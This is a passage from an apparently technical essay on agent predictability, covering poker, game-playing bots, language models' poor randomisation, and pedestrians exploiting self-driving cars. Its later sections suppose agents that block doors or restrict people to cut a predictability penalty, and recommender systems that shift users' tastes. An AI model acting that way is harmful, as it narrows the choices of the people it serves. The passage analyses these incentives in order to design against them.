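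A bluff risks $1 to win a pot of $1. If the second player calls with probability c, a bluff earns (1 − c) − c more than checking, which is 0 when c is one half. So the second player calls half of the bets, and the first player bluffs with half of the losing hands. The first player then wins $0.25 per deal on average.

The next table shows what happens when the first player bluffs at another rate and the second player knows it.

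| Share of losing hands bluffed | Best response to a bet | First player's average winnings | Mutual information between hand and action | Average policy entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | fold | $0 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 25% | fold | $0.125 | 0.55 bits | 0.41 bits |
| 50% | either | $0.25 | 0.31 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 75% | call | $0.125 | 0.14 bits | 0.41 bits |
| 100% | call | $0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

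If the first player never bluffs, a bet always means a winning hand, so the second player folds and loses only the $0.50 already in the pot. If the first player always bluffs, the second player always calls and wins $1.50 half of the time. Either way, the first player loses the whole advantage of seeing the cards. The second player also has to mix calling and folding. A second player who always calls loses $0.50 per deal on average to an opponent who knows this and never bluffs. Always folding loses the same amount.

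For a bet of x times the pot, the same reasoning gives a bluffing rate of x/(1 + x) and a calling rate of 1/(1 + x). But part of the best strategy is predictable. A first player who can choose the bet size should always bet everything, because their winnings, x/(2(1 + x)), grow with the size of the bet. The second player's calling rate can also vary somewhat against bets that a good opponent would not make. Ganzfried shows that when each player has $2 to bet, the second player can call a $1 bet with any probability between one half and two thirds and still be in equilibrium.

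Whether a simplicity bias would harm a poker player seems to depend on how simplicity is measured (see the last two columns of the table). A penalty on policy entropy favours the two extremes, where the player wins nothing. A heavy penalty on mutual information favours a player who bets every hand, because that player's bets reveal nothing about the cards. You and colleagues penalise trajectory entropy. A poker player's state has to include the betting so far, so the next state reveals every action, and the exact trajectory entropy is 0 for all five strategies. Their method might therefore not discourage bluffing, since even an imperfect predictor could learn to read the last action from the betting record.

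This would be fairly easy to test. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released software that computes exact exploitability in five large games with hidden information. In over 7,000 training runs, they found that algorithms designed for such games did not outperform generic ones like PPO. Adding each of the penalties to PPO and measuring exploitability at several trade-off weights would show which penalties make the agent more exploitable, and by how much.

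### Hidden cards can replace coin tosses

A poker player must be unpredictable to the opponent but doesn't need a random policy. Suppose the losing hand in Ganzfried's game comes in two equally likely colours, red and black, and the first player bluffs only with red ones. This policy is deterministic, so its entropy is 0. But the opponent can't see the card and faces a bluff one time in three after a bet, so the first player still wins $0.25. Like the agent that copies the lamp, this player is fully predictable to anyone with the same information.

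In Texas hold'em, a player may hold any of about a thousand two-card hands by the last round of betting, so a fixed list of hands to bluff with can come close to almost any bluffing frequency. In *Fast Payoff Matrix Sparsification Techniques for Structured Extensive-Form Games*, Farina and Sandholm (2021) tested deterministic strategies on eight final betting rounds from the 2017 match in which the program Libratus beat four top professionals. In all eight, the deterministic strategy that does best against an opponent who knows it kept at least 98.26% of the value of the game.

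That result weakens the case that poker needs a random policy, but it covers only one player in the last round. In four of the eight rounds, the search was also feasible only with restricted bet sizes.

In practice, making a poker program's strategy more deterministic after training has consistently improved its results, according to *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015). Dropping one program's least likely actions also made it harder to exploit, though one would expect the opposite. A plausible reason is that the small probabilities a program assigns to actions are often errors from an imperfect calculation.

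Obscuro, a superhuman program for a version of chess in which players can't see all of the opponent's pieces, works on a similar principle. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) explains that Obscuro chooses randomly among at most three moves, and in some situations always plays the move to which it gives the highest probability. In some games with hidden cards, choosing randomly only hurts. *Game-theoretic analysis of Guts Poker* (2021) proves that a simplified form of Guts has a unique best strategy, which is deterministic.

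### Complex play without randomness

A task can require complex behaviour that is still predictable. In chess and Go, both players see the whole board and move in turn, so a player can in principle work backwards from the final positions to find a best move for every earlier one. The resulting strategy is deterministic, but an opponent who has memorised it still can't get a better result than if both sides played perfectly. The strategy is extremely complex, because the best move may depend on the position of a single piece or stone.

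In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy ignores everything that has happened, so the mutual information between states and actions is 0. By that measure, no strategy is simpler. Limiting mutual information therefore wouldn't hurt a rock-paper-scissors player, though it would badly hurt performance in chess and in tasks without opponents, such as sorting parcels. A poker player has to respond to the cards while concealing them, so their actions must depend partly on the cards and still be somewhat unpredictable.

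No program plays Go perfectly, though, and an opponent can exploit the mistakes in a fixed strategy. Lanctot and colleagues cite attacks published in 2022, whose targets included strong Go programs, as evidence that even expert-level agents can be vulnerable to an adversary. Suppose a program misplays one line in a thousand. Ordinary opponents will rarely come across it, so the program will have an excellent record. But an attacker who can practise against the program only has to find the line once and can then repeat it in every game.

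Randomness is at best a partial defence. If the program chose randomly between two equally good moves at ten points, the attacker would reach the mistake about once in a thousand games. But if the program misjudges a whole class of positions, the attacker can probably reach one of them by another route. Randomising only makes the mistake harder to find, while correcting it would solve the problem. So the attacks on Go programs are better evidence against trusting a strong average record than for unpredictable play.

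### Programs that predict each other

The safest strategy doesn't take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes. A player who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random breaks even on average, even against someone who always throws rock. To do better, the player has to predict the opponent, and acting on a prediction creates a pattern that the opponent may be able to predict in turn.

Lanctot and colleagues studied this with 43 rock-paper-scissors programs from two competitions held in the early 2000s. Of these, 25 were competition entries and 18 were simpler programs added by the organiser. Each match lasted 1,000 rounds. For each program, they trained a neural network to predict the next throw from the last 20 rounds. The networks' accuracy on the entries ranged from 48% to 94%, compared with 33% for guessing. Accuracy was 100% for the program that always throws rock.

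If an opponent correctly predicts a program's throw with probability a, and the other two throws are equally likely, the opponent gains 1.5a − 0.5 points per round on average, or 0.22 points at 48% accuracy and 0.91 at 94%. These figures are rough because many of the programs change their behaviour when they start losing.

The network also learned habits that different programmers shared. After training on games among 30 of the programs, it predicted the other 13 with 56% accuracy when they played each other. An opponent may therefore be able to exploit an agent it has never played.

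| Player | Average score per match | Most that any of the 43 programs won from it |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (winner of the second competition) | 288 | 4 |
| PopRL (reinforcement learning) | 258 | 11 |
| IocaineBot (winner of the first competition) | 255 | 5 |
| PhasenBott | 232 | 112 |
| Uniformly random | 0 | 9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

The random player's 9 is due to chance. Greenberg won a lot and lost little, so a program can exploit its opponents without being easy for them to exploit. A stronger opponent might do better against it. Learning algorithms trained against each of the 43 programs often found weaknesses that the other programs had missed.

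Reinforcement-learning agents that practised against another learner of the same type did much worse. A standard agent with a memory of one round lost 531 points per match on average, and an opponent suited to exploiting it could win nearly every round. A memory of ten rounds brought it close to random play. Adding a bonus for policy entropy also made one of the algorithms less exploitable. That result is some of the most direct evidence that rewarding randomness, the opposite of a simplicity bias, can help an agent that faces opponents.

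People also find it hard to be random. Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026), in *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*, note that people who try typically alternate too often and repeat themselves too little. They had nine people play each other in 108 matches of 300 rounds. When a player tended to counter the opponent's most frequent recent throw, the opponent's throws tended to become more varied afterwards, most clearly if they had been lopsided before. A few sequences were harder to compress than any the researchers had recorded from people playing a random program. Pressure from an opponent may therefore make people less predictable, but the evidence is only suggestive because the study had just nine participants and did not control how they played.

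### Can language models randomise?

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found that the training that makes language models helpful tends to make them worse at playing mixed strategies, even though they choose each token at random from a probability distribution. It compared Llama 3.1 in its *base* form, trained only to predict text, with four *aligned* versions, trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

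The models played rock-paper-scissors, and a form of hide-and-seek with seven hiding places, against a program that could see the probability they gave each move and countered the most likely one. The table shows the percentage of rounds that models with 70 billion parameters won, minus the percentage they lost.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0 | 71 |
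| Base model | −15 | 51 |
| Tulu-SFT | −21 | 6 |
| Tulu-Full | −34 | −34 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50 | −38 |

The base model was also exploitable, but less so than any aligned version, and the same was true at 8 billion parameters. Aligned models became more deterministic after a win or a tie than after a loss. When West and Potts asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the aligned models strongly favoured 7. When asked for ten numbers in a row, those models mostly avoided repeats, although a random sequence of that length usually contains about three.

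Tulu-SFT, which learned only by imitating example answers, came closest to the base model in three of the four comparisons. The versions also trained on people's preferences were mostly more predictable. This fits the entropy collapse that reinforcement learning can cause, but all these models come from one base model, so other model families might behave differently.

Newer models still have the problem. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) tested whether models could draw samples from 448 known distributions. A model passed a problem if a statistical test could not distinguish 100 of its answers from real samples. No model passed more than 40% of the problems. A Qwen model with only 2 billion parameters passed 18%, more than GPT-5.4 (15%) or Claude Sonnet 4.6 (5%). Reasoning before answering helped somewhat.

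In November 2026, Foster published a test of six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of the six is its developer's most capable model. The models played a game in which two players each choose one of two actions, and one player wants to match the other's choice while the other wants to avoid a match. Foster varied the matching player's prize when both chose the action called Top. As in the guarding example, a player's best mixture depends on the *opponent's* payoffs, so the matching player should choose Top half the time, however large this prize is. With the largest prize, all six models chose Top at least 95% of the time when they reasoned before answering. People did much the same in an earlier experiment, in which 96% chose Top.

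In a sample of replies, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and, in the other player's role, Haiku often worked out the equilibrium but then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". *Failure to Mix* (2025) had reported the same gap between working out a mixed strategy and carrying it out.

Foster also removed the game and told the models which probabilities to use. With unequal probabilities, they chose the likelier action almost every time, even when it should have come up only two times in three. The pattern changed when Foster showed them their own past choices. When Gemma had to choose each action with probability one half, all 48 of its sequences of ten choices contained exactly five of each, compared with a quarter of random sequences. Most of the models reached the right frequencies by alternating.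 *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models in another game also alternated to reach an even split. An opponent who notices the alternation can exploit it as easily as the cycle of rock, paper and scissors.

One remedy is to have the model make its own random numbers. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) told a model to write a random string and then calculate its choice from it, for instance by adding up the character codes and taking the remainder after division by three. Biases in single characters largely cancel out in the sum. Against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs that look for patterns, the model roughly broke even over matches of 100 rounds. It did worse when the prompt only told it to choose at random, and lost consistently when the prompt let it choose freely.

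Foster instead gave the models a tool that returns random numbers. When the instructions stated the probabilities, the average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. In the game, however, the models chose whether to use the tool, and Gemma used it in only 7% of decisions when the prize for Top was larger than in the basic game. An opponent who knew a model's habits could still earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models. Foster found no significant gain against Haiku and Luna, which used the tool most of the time. Foster recommends giving the model both the probabilities and the tool when the right probabilities are known.

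## Can predictable behaviour harm the people around an agent?

A robot or self-driving car that behaves predictably can harm other people. Someone may stand too close to a robot arm because they think they know where it will go. A passenger may get stuck in a self-driving car because people outside know it will stop for them. An agent trained to keep uncertainty low may also restrict what the people around it can do. The evidence for all three harms is thin, and for the last it consists of an argument and some simulated obstacles.

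### Standing too close to a familiar robot

People keep their distance from a machine partly because they don't know what it will do. As they learn its habits, they can safely move somewhat closer, but they may move too close.

In *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether people learn to predict a robot's movements by watching it. They used HERB, the two-armed robot from their legibility experiment. Online, 25 people watched 13 videos of HERB reaching for a bottle at different places on a table. Before and after, they tried to pick out HERB's real movement from three candidates, and their accuracy rose from 62% to 77%. Another group watched HERB use its shoulder more and its wrist less, which looked less natural. Their accuracy rose from 34%, about chance, to 48%. Training didn't help with bottle positions at the edge of the table that the videos had left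 out, but people in the first group still rated their confidence in predicting the arm at 5.8 out of 7.

Another 16 people then took part with the real robot, eight with each kind of motion. The researchers told them that the arm would reach for the bottle, and asked them to stand as close to it as they could while still feeling confident that it would not hit them. They did this before and after the training, and the average distance fell from about 86 cm to 67 cm.

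The new distance was about right on average, which left little margin for anyone who misjudged it. Five of the eight people who had learned the natural motion stood too close, as did three of the eight who had learned the other motion. The published test statistic is consistent with a total of three people standing too close before training, and the increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it could prevent over-trust.

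The experiment supports that suggestion only weakly. If the type of motion made no difference, a gap at least as large as five against three would still occur about 62% of the time. Participants were also told to stand as close as they dared, whereas people at work can leave more room. The less natural motion came from the same planner with different weights on the joints, so the experiment compared expected and unexpected patterns of motion, neither of which was erratic.

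An erratic arm would be safer only if people backed away by more than the danger zone grew, and the study gives some reason to doubt that they would. Before they knew anything about how HERB moved, people stood 86 cm away on average, and one stood about 50 cm away, although the arm could reach them at 114 cm. It seems better to keep the arm predictable and protect people in another way, for instance by marking a line on the floor or slowing the arm when someone is within reach.

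People's feet moved 19 cm, but their ratings of how comfortable they would feel working beside the robot hardly changed (from 6.52 to 6.56 out of 7), so a questionnaire would not have revealed the problem.

### Cars that always give way

Pedestrians also learn what cars will do. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models road crossings as a game of chicken, in which the pedestrian and the car each gain by going first, but both do badly if neither gives way. Pedestrians usually wait for human drivers, even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. But they can step out in front of a self-driving car if they know it will stop.

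*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) gives numerical payoffs for a similar game, in which a cyclist meets a car at a pedestrian crossing. The table shows the cyclist's payoffs.

| Cyclist's choice | Self-driving car stops | Self-driving car keeps going | Human driver stops | Human driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
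| Wait | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Get off and walk across | 15 | −400 | 15 | −400 |
| Cycle across | 20 | −500 | 20 | −500 |

In one model, a self-driving car's payoffs make stopping always its best choice. The cyclist knows this and rides straight across. With a human driver, there is an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. The driver keeps going only 2.7% of the time, but that is enough to make the cyclist wait 94% of the time.

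The researchers chose these payoffs themselves, and the equilibrium is not a realistic picture of traffic, since both sides would wait in 91% of encounters. In *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* (2023), 32 pairs of people in linked driving and walking simulators varied a great deal and did not follow the Nash equilibrium. The basic incentive doesn't depend on the exact numbers, though. If crossing at once gains g and a collision costs L, crossing pays whenever the chance q that the car fails to stop is small enough:

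$$q < \frac{g}{g+L}.$$

If stepping in front of a car would save a pedestrian 10 seconds, and the pedestrian would give up a million seconds to avoid a collision, stepping out is worthwhile only when the chance of being hit is below about 1 in 100,000. A tiny amount of unpredictability in the car's behaviour would therefore in principle deter people from stepping out. But a designer would have to build a car that occasionally runs someone over on purpose, which is indefensible.

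Chicken also differs from poker in that some kinds of predictability help a player win. A train is very predictable, and people keep off the track because they know it can't stop in time. People can exploit a car when they can count on it to give way. Its makers can't solve this by announcing that it will keep going, because everyone knows it will brake.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a vehicle that didn't always give way. When it and a pedestrian were on course to reach the same point at the same time, it chose randomly between full and half speed, using probabilities calculated from game theory. It became more likely to slow down as the two got closer, but never certain to. An operator on board could cut the power at any time. Twenty-seven people made 20 crossings each, and they also became more likely to give way as they approached,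 much as the theory predicts.

The pedestrians behaved as if a collision were only as bad as a three-second delay. That isn't surprising, because the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and they knew about the operator. They won 57% of the contested moments, but this figure is weak evidence about real streets, because the researchers moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close.

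The operator made three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved all said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. This is direct evidence that these pedestrians exploited the one part of the system they could rely on to stop them getting hurt, but it amounts to three incidents in 540 crossings, and the experiment had no comparison with a vehicle that always gave way.

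The US Department of Transportation's *In a Simulation, Pedestrians Crossing the Road* (2022) summarises British virtual-reality research in which pedestrians left a smaller safety margin when they crossed in front of an automated vehicle with no driver present. They may have been confident that the vehicle would stop, or they may simply have misjudged. If the vehicle fails to stop, the pedestrian has made the same mistake as the people who stood too close to HERB.

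Real self-driving cars sometimes fail to stop for pedestrians. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that a journalist in San Francisco recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars driving past as he tried to cross. Anyone who assumed that these cars always give way would have been in danger.

### Who pays for a car's caution

When a car gives way to everyone, pedestrians get across sooner, but its passengers and the people in the traffic behind take longer to arrive. One reader quoted in Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) describes Waymo cars that freeze at minor obstacles and cause traffic jams. This is only one reader's impression, and the cause might be a perception problem as much as giving way too readily.

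Passengers can be endangered as well as delayed. Hoodline (2026) lists several cases from 2024 in which people trapped passengers in a robotaxi. In one, a man covered the car's sensors. In another, men blocked the car and tried to get a woman's phone number. The car stopped and stayed put each time. A passenger quoted in The Washington Post's *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024) said, "All the safety things then become unsafe if someone is following you." She was afraid of leading her pursuers to her home and didn't know how to change the car's route.

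In SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026), a rider says he felt safer than he would have with a human driver, because the car's cameras were recording and a driver might have panicked. Individual stories like this one don't show whether robotaxi passengers face more harassment than other passengers.

If pedestrians take advantage of autonomous vehicles that predictably yield, cities could respond by restricting pedestrians. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, mentions fences, fewer crossings and stricter enforcement against jaywalking. According to Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles*, pedestrians who break the new rules would then bear most of the liability for accidents. Millard-Ball also sees a chance to build streets around pedestrians instead and keep cars at the edge of busy districts.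 A passenger might see pedestrians as exploiting the cars, but everyone on foot would be better off.

Fines might work less well in practice than in theory. Michieli and Badia add a fine of 15 to their game, after which the cyclist waits and the car drives on. But the fine only cuts the payoff for cycling across from 20 to 5, which is still more than the 3 the cyclist originally got for waiting. The result changes because they also raise the payoff for waiting to at least 15, reasoning that waiting is now the correct thing to do. They also assume that every offender pays.

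Waymo has responded by making its cars less deferential. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), the cars used to let others go first at stop signs, but have since become impatient with pedestrians and begun to bend traffic laws. In an extract published on Human Progress, Waymo's Chris Ludwick says that overly passive cars become disruptive and that the company needed "confidently assertive" ones to expand in San Francisco. This change shifts some of the burden back to other road users. People can learn an assertive car's habits as well as a timid one's, so being assertive doesn't require a car to behave randomly.

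### Making other people predictable

An agent can also become easier to predict by changing its surroundings. Predictability-Aware RL penalises uncertainty about the next state. If the state includes people, uncertainty about their choices adds to the penalty just as a slippery floor does, and the agent can reduce the penalty by avoiding people or limiting their choices.

This is an inference from the formula, and Jarne Ornia and colleagues did not test it with people. But their simulated robot learned to give up some reward to switch off moving obstacles, in a task they modelled on robots working around humans.

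Suppose a delivery robot works in a corridor with four rooms. On each trip it meets a person who is about to enter one of them. All four seem equally likely to the robot, so it has 2 bits of uncertainty. The robot can leave every door clear or park carts in front of some of them, which takes time and slightly reduces its reward. If a cart blocks the room the person wants, they pick one of the others at random. The robot's total score is its reward minus k times the number of bits of uncertainty.

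| Doors left clear | Uncertainty about the person | Robot's reward | Total at k = 0.02 | Total at k = 0.07 | Total at k = 0.15 | Person can enter the room they want |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 bits | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 bits | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 25% |

At the lowest weight, the robot does best to leave all the doors clear. It does best to block two at k = 0.07 and three at k = 0.15. The calculation doesn't use the last column. An easy way to affect people and a large enough weight are enough to make the robot block doors, even if it has no goal concerning people.

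How the robot can reduce the penalty also depends on what it observes. If its state includes only people nearby, it can work somewhere else. If cameras throughout the building add everyone's position to its state, moving away no longer helps, and the robot can reduce the penalty only by restricting people.

Avoiding people can be harmless or even welcome, as when a warehouse robot keeps clear of staff, but in a hospital it could be a serious fault. The penalty for unpredictability would be largest around people whose movements are hardest to predict, such as small children and confused patients, some of whom may need the robot most.

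Surprise-minimising agents could have an even stronger incentive of this kind. As Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe it, a method published by Berseth and colleagues in 2021 estimates how often the agent visits each state and penalises it for visiting rare ones. Suppose the person in the corridor goes round the four rooms in a fixed order. The entropy rate is 0, because each room determines the next. But each room accounts for only a quarter of the visits, so the surprise is 2 bits every time. A surprise-minimising robot would therefore gain by keeping the person in one room, even though it could already predict every move.

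Recommender systems can benefit from predictable people without any such penalty. Suppose a service shows a user one of two kinds of video and earns a point if it picks the kind the user wants at that moment. If the user is equally likely to want either kind, the service can be right only half the time, as in the matching game. If it can shift the user's taste so that they want one kind nine times in ten, it can be right 90% of the time. A system that maximises its long-run score therefore has an incentive to shift the user's taste, whether or not the user would have wanted it to.

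In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue more broadly that even a truthful system that does what people intend can narrow their choices, because it also influences what they come to intend. In their simulations of systems that learn to recommend actions, small chance biases could grow. The systems could drastically change people's values even when their influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. Because the people were also simulated, the results show that the mechanism can work, but not how often real systems have this effect.

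### Penalising only the agent's own uncertainty

An obvious remedy is to penalise an agent only for the uncertainty its own actions create. The penalty could be the mutual information between the agent's action and the next state, which is the part of the uncertainty that Predictability-Aware RL leaves out. A robot with fixed habits would then incur no penalty, however many doors people could use, so it would have no reason to block any.

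A penalty based on that measure would encourage an erratic robot to seek out slippery floors. The coin-tossing robot's penalty would be 1 bit per step on a dry floor but only 0.53 bits on a floor where it slips one time in ten, because the slips partly hide its choices.

The designer could instead penalise only uncertainty about the robot's own position, but people affect that position too. Suppose a robot with fixed habits drives through a passage where a person steps in front of it one time in four, and an automatic brake then holds it still. The table compares four penalties, in bits per step, and includes the floor where the robot slips one time in ten.

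| What the penalty measures | Open passage | Passage closed to people | Slippery floor, nobody nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the whole next state | 0.81 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Uncertainty about the robot's next position | 0.81 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Uncertainty about the robot's next position, given what the person does | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Policy entropy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two penalties reward the robot for keeping people out of the passage. Policy entropy does not, but it also gives the robot no reason to avoid the slippery floor. Only the third penalty discourages slipping without rewarding the robot for keeping people out.

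The third penalty has drawbacks, though. The designer has to specify which parts of the state are people, and the agent's model needs their movements as an input. If the model also takes the robot's action as an input, as in Predictability-Aware RL, the penalty doesn't discourage the robot's own random choices, so the designer would need to penalise policy entropy as well. And someone who can't see the person in the passage will still be surprised when the robot suddenly stops.

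A better penalty also doesn't remove every reason to restrict people. A robot that never has to brake makes more deliveries, so the task reward alone might favour closing the passage. Mitelut and colleagues propose making preserving human agency a separate goal and setting fixed limits on how far a system may influence people's values. In the corridor, the designer could subtract at least k from the robot's reward for every bit of choice it takes away, which would cancel what it gains from blocking doors. But a penalty measured in bits treats every door equally, whether it leads to a broom cupboard or a fire exit. A rule that the robot must never block a door would be simpler and probably safer.

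## How can an agent's predictability be matched to its task?

Suppose an agent makes a delivery every day by one of two routes. Each route is the better one on half of the days, at random, and only the agent knows which. The better route earns 10 points and the worse one 6, so an agent that always takes the same route earns 8 on average. A partner has to meet the agent along the way, and adds c points by guessing the route correctly. The agent has three options:

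- It can take the better route every day without telling anyone. The partner guesses right half the time, so the pair earns 10 + c/2.
- It can always take the same route. Once the partner has learned which one, the pair earns 8 + c.
- It can take the better route and announce it every morning, at a cost of m. The pair then earns 10 + c − m.

The fixed route beats unannounced switching when c is more than 4. Announced switching beats the fixed route when m is less than 2, and beats unannounced switching when m is less than c/2.

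| Value of a correct guess (c) | Switch unannounced | Fixed route | Announce, m = 1 | Announce, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| 8 | 14 | 16 | 17 | 15 |

So even when the partner benefits a lot from predicting the agent, repetitive behaviour is the best choice only if announcements carry a large penalty. If the partner can see what makes a route better, for instance by reading the same traffic report, switching without an announcement already earns 10 + c.

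How often the agent needs to depart from its habit also matters. Suppose one route is better on nine days out of ten. On the tenth day, sticking to it still loses 4 points and saves c, so the threshold for c stays at 4. But the fixed route now loses only 0.4 points per day on average, so a daily announcement is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.4. Announcing only the exceptions would lose fewer points. This beats the fixed route when an announcement loses less than 4 points, and beats unannounced switching when it loses less than c. But a partner who misses an announcement will confidently wait on the wrong route.

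### Setting the trade-off weight

Suppose the designer instead subtracts λ points for each bit of uncertainty about the agent's route, without modeling the partner. The right λ then depends on how often each route is better, even if the value of a correct guess, c, stays the same. When the routes are equally likely to be better, switching adds 1 bit and earns 2 points more than the fixed route, so the agent stops switching once λ exceeds 2. It should stop once c exceeds 4, so the right λ is half of c. When one route is better nine days out of ten, switching adds 0.47 bits and earns 0.4 points more, and the right λ is only about a fifth of c.

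Grid search is the simplest way to choose a weight. You and colleagues tried weights of 0.00001 and 0.0001 on all six of their locomotion tasks and chose one for each. They say this takes a lot of computation, and each training run took a million steps. If a grid search compares the trained agents by return alone, it will find the weight that most helps the agent learn the task, which may do little for predictability. Both weights that You and colleagues tried were far below the one that made the walking robot much more regular. A coarse grid can also miss an abrupt change, like the one in the roundabout.

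A second approach is to fix a budget of B bits and let the training program find the price. Eysenbach and colleagues do this in RPC with the update

$$\log\lambda \leftarrow \log\lambda + \eta\,(\text{bits used} - B),$$

where η is a small step size. They start λ at 0.000001, so at first the agent learns the task almost without a penalty. With their settings, log λ rises by about 0.0003 per update while the agent is over budget, so λ would take roughly 38,000 updates to reach 0.1. The advantage is that the budget doesn't depend on the units of reward. If the designer doubles every reward, the price also doubles and the agent's behaviour stays the same, whereas a fixed weight would lose half its effect.

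The designer needs to know how many bits the task requires, which is rarely obvious. The parcel robot needed 3, and any smaller budget led to sorting errors. The update does not protect the reward if the budget is too small. However, the value at which λ settles shows roughly how much more reward the agent could earn with one more bit, and the designer can compare this gain with the difficulty that bit would cause a partner.

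The reverse approach is to protect the reward and reduce entropy as far as the remaining room allows:

$$\min_\pi \; \text{entropy}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \ge J_{\min}.$$

The training program could raise the weight while the return is above the minimum and lower it when the return falls below that minimum. Jarne Ornia and colleagues set their weight k by hand, but mention in a footnote that methods for handling several objectives could solve the problem instead. One method they cite ranks the objectives, so an agent could first learn to earn a high return and then become more predictable without giving up much of that return.

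The table uses their published results to illustrate the effect of a minimum. It shows the largest weight they tested at which agents kept at least 90% of plain PPO's return.

| Task | Return of plain PPO | 90% minimum | Largest tested weight that meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3,145 | 2,831 | 0.05 |
| Ant | 3,014 | 2,713 | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,192 | 4,673 | 0.25 |
| Highway | 18.88 | 16.99 | 1 |
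| Roundabout | 29.26 | 26.33 | 0.1 |

The same minimum return leads to weights that differ by a factor of 20 across tasks, which is a good reason not to copy a weight from one task to another. The returns are noisy, though, and on Ant the return at a weight of 0.1 is only 79 points below the minimum.

For this approach, the designer needs to know what return is possible without the penalty and how much of it to give up. Choosing how much to give up is harder. With a minimum of 8 points in the delivery example, the agent would always take the same route, even if its partner gained nothing from guessing correctly.

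Estimating the weight from features of the task before any training would save computation. You et al. leave this to future work and suggest the dimension of the state space (the number of values that describe the state) as one such feature. The weights they chose show no clear pattern by dimension. Walker Walk, with 24 dimensions, got the larger weight, while two tasks with fewer dimensions (15 and 17) and three with more (51 to 78) got the smaller one. Six tasks and two candidate weights are too few to rule out a relationship, but estimating the weight this way requires data on which weights worked for many earlier tasks.

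The number of forces an agent controls may still help a designer scale the penalty. The logarithm in the penalty is a sum over those forces, so it tends to be larger for a humanoid with 21 than for a hopper with 4. Dividing it by the number of forces would make weights easier to compare between agents. The designer would also have to find out whether anyone needs to predict the robot, and what those people can see.

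None of these methods measures what a partner gains. A designer could measure this gain in a test with people, or could postpone choosing the weight on predictability by making it an input to the agent and varying it during training. The user could adjust it after training. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) trained an Overcooked agent this way, though its adjustable weights were for kitchen jobs, not predictability.

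### Readable to teammates and opaque to opponents

A single weight on predictability doesn't work well when an agent has both teammates and opponents. For example, a footballer's pass should surprise the defenders but not the teammate receiving it.

Strouse and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained agents either to reveal their goals or to hide them. To the agent's expected return they add

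$$\beta\, I(A;G\mid S),$$

where the mutual information is the number of bits that an action A reveals about the goal G to someone who can see the state S. Suppose an agent is heading for one of two doors, each equally likely. If it walks straight ahead at first whichever door it wants, its first steps reveal 0 bits. If it turns towards the right door immediately, they reveal 1 bit. A positive β favours the early turn, much like legible motion, and a negative β favours delaying it.

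They tested this in two simple games in which a second agent did not know the first one's goal. The second agent earned more when the first had learned to reveal its goal, and less when the first had learned to hide it. The first agent needed no model of the second and no practice with it. This is convenient, but it means the method treats all observers alike. If a teammate and an opponent see the same actions and know the same things, an agent can't reveal its goal to one and hide it from the other.

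The same limit applies to any penalty on entropy. A designer might want to maximise

$$J(\pi) - \alpha\,H(A\mid \text{what the teammate knows}) + \beta\,H(A\mid \text{what the opponent knows}).$$

If the teammate and the opponent have the same information, the two entropies are equal and the expression reduces to J(π) + (β − α)H, so the agent becomes either more predictable to both or less predictable to both. To be more predictable to the teammate than to the opponent, it has to give the teammate information that the opponent lacks.

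A random signal shared only between teammates lets them predict each other without becoming predictable to an opponent. Suppose two teammates each choose left or right without communicating, and an opponent tries to guess their choice. The team wins if both choose the same side and the opponent guesses the other side.

| How the team chooses | Teammates match | Team wins against an opponent who knows the method |
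|---|---|---|
| Always left | 100% | 0% |
| Each tosses a coin | 50% | 25% |
| Both follow one secret coin toss | 100% | 50% |

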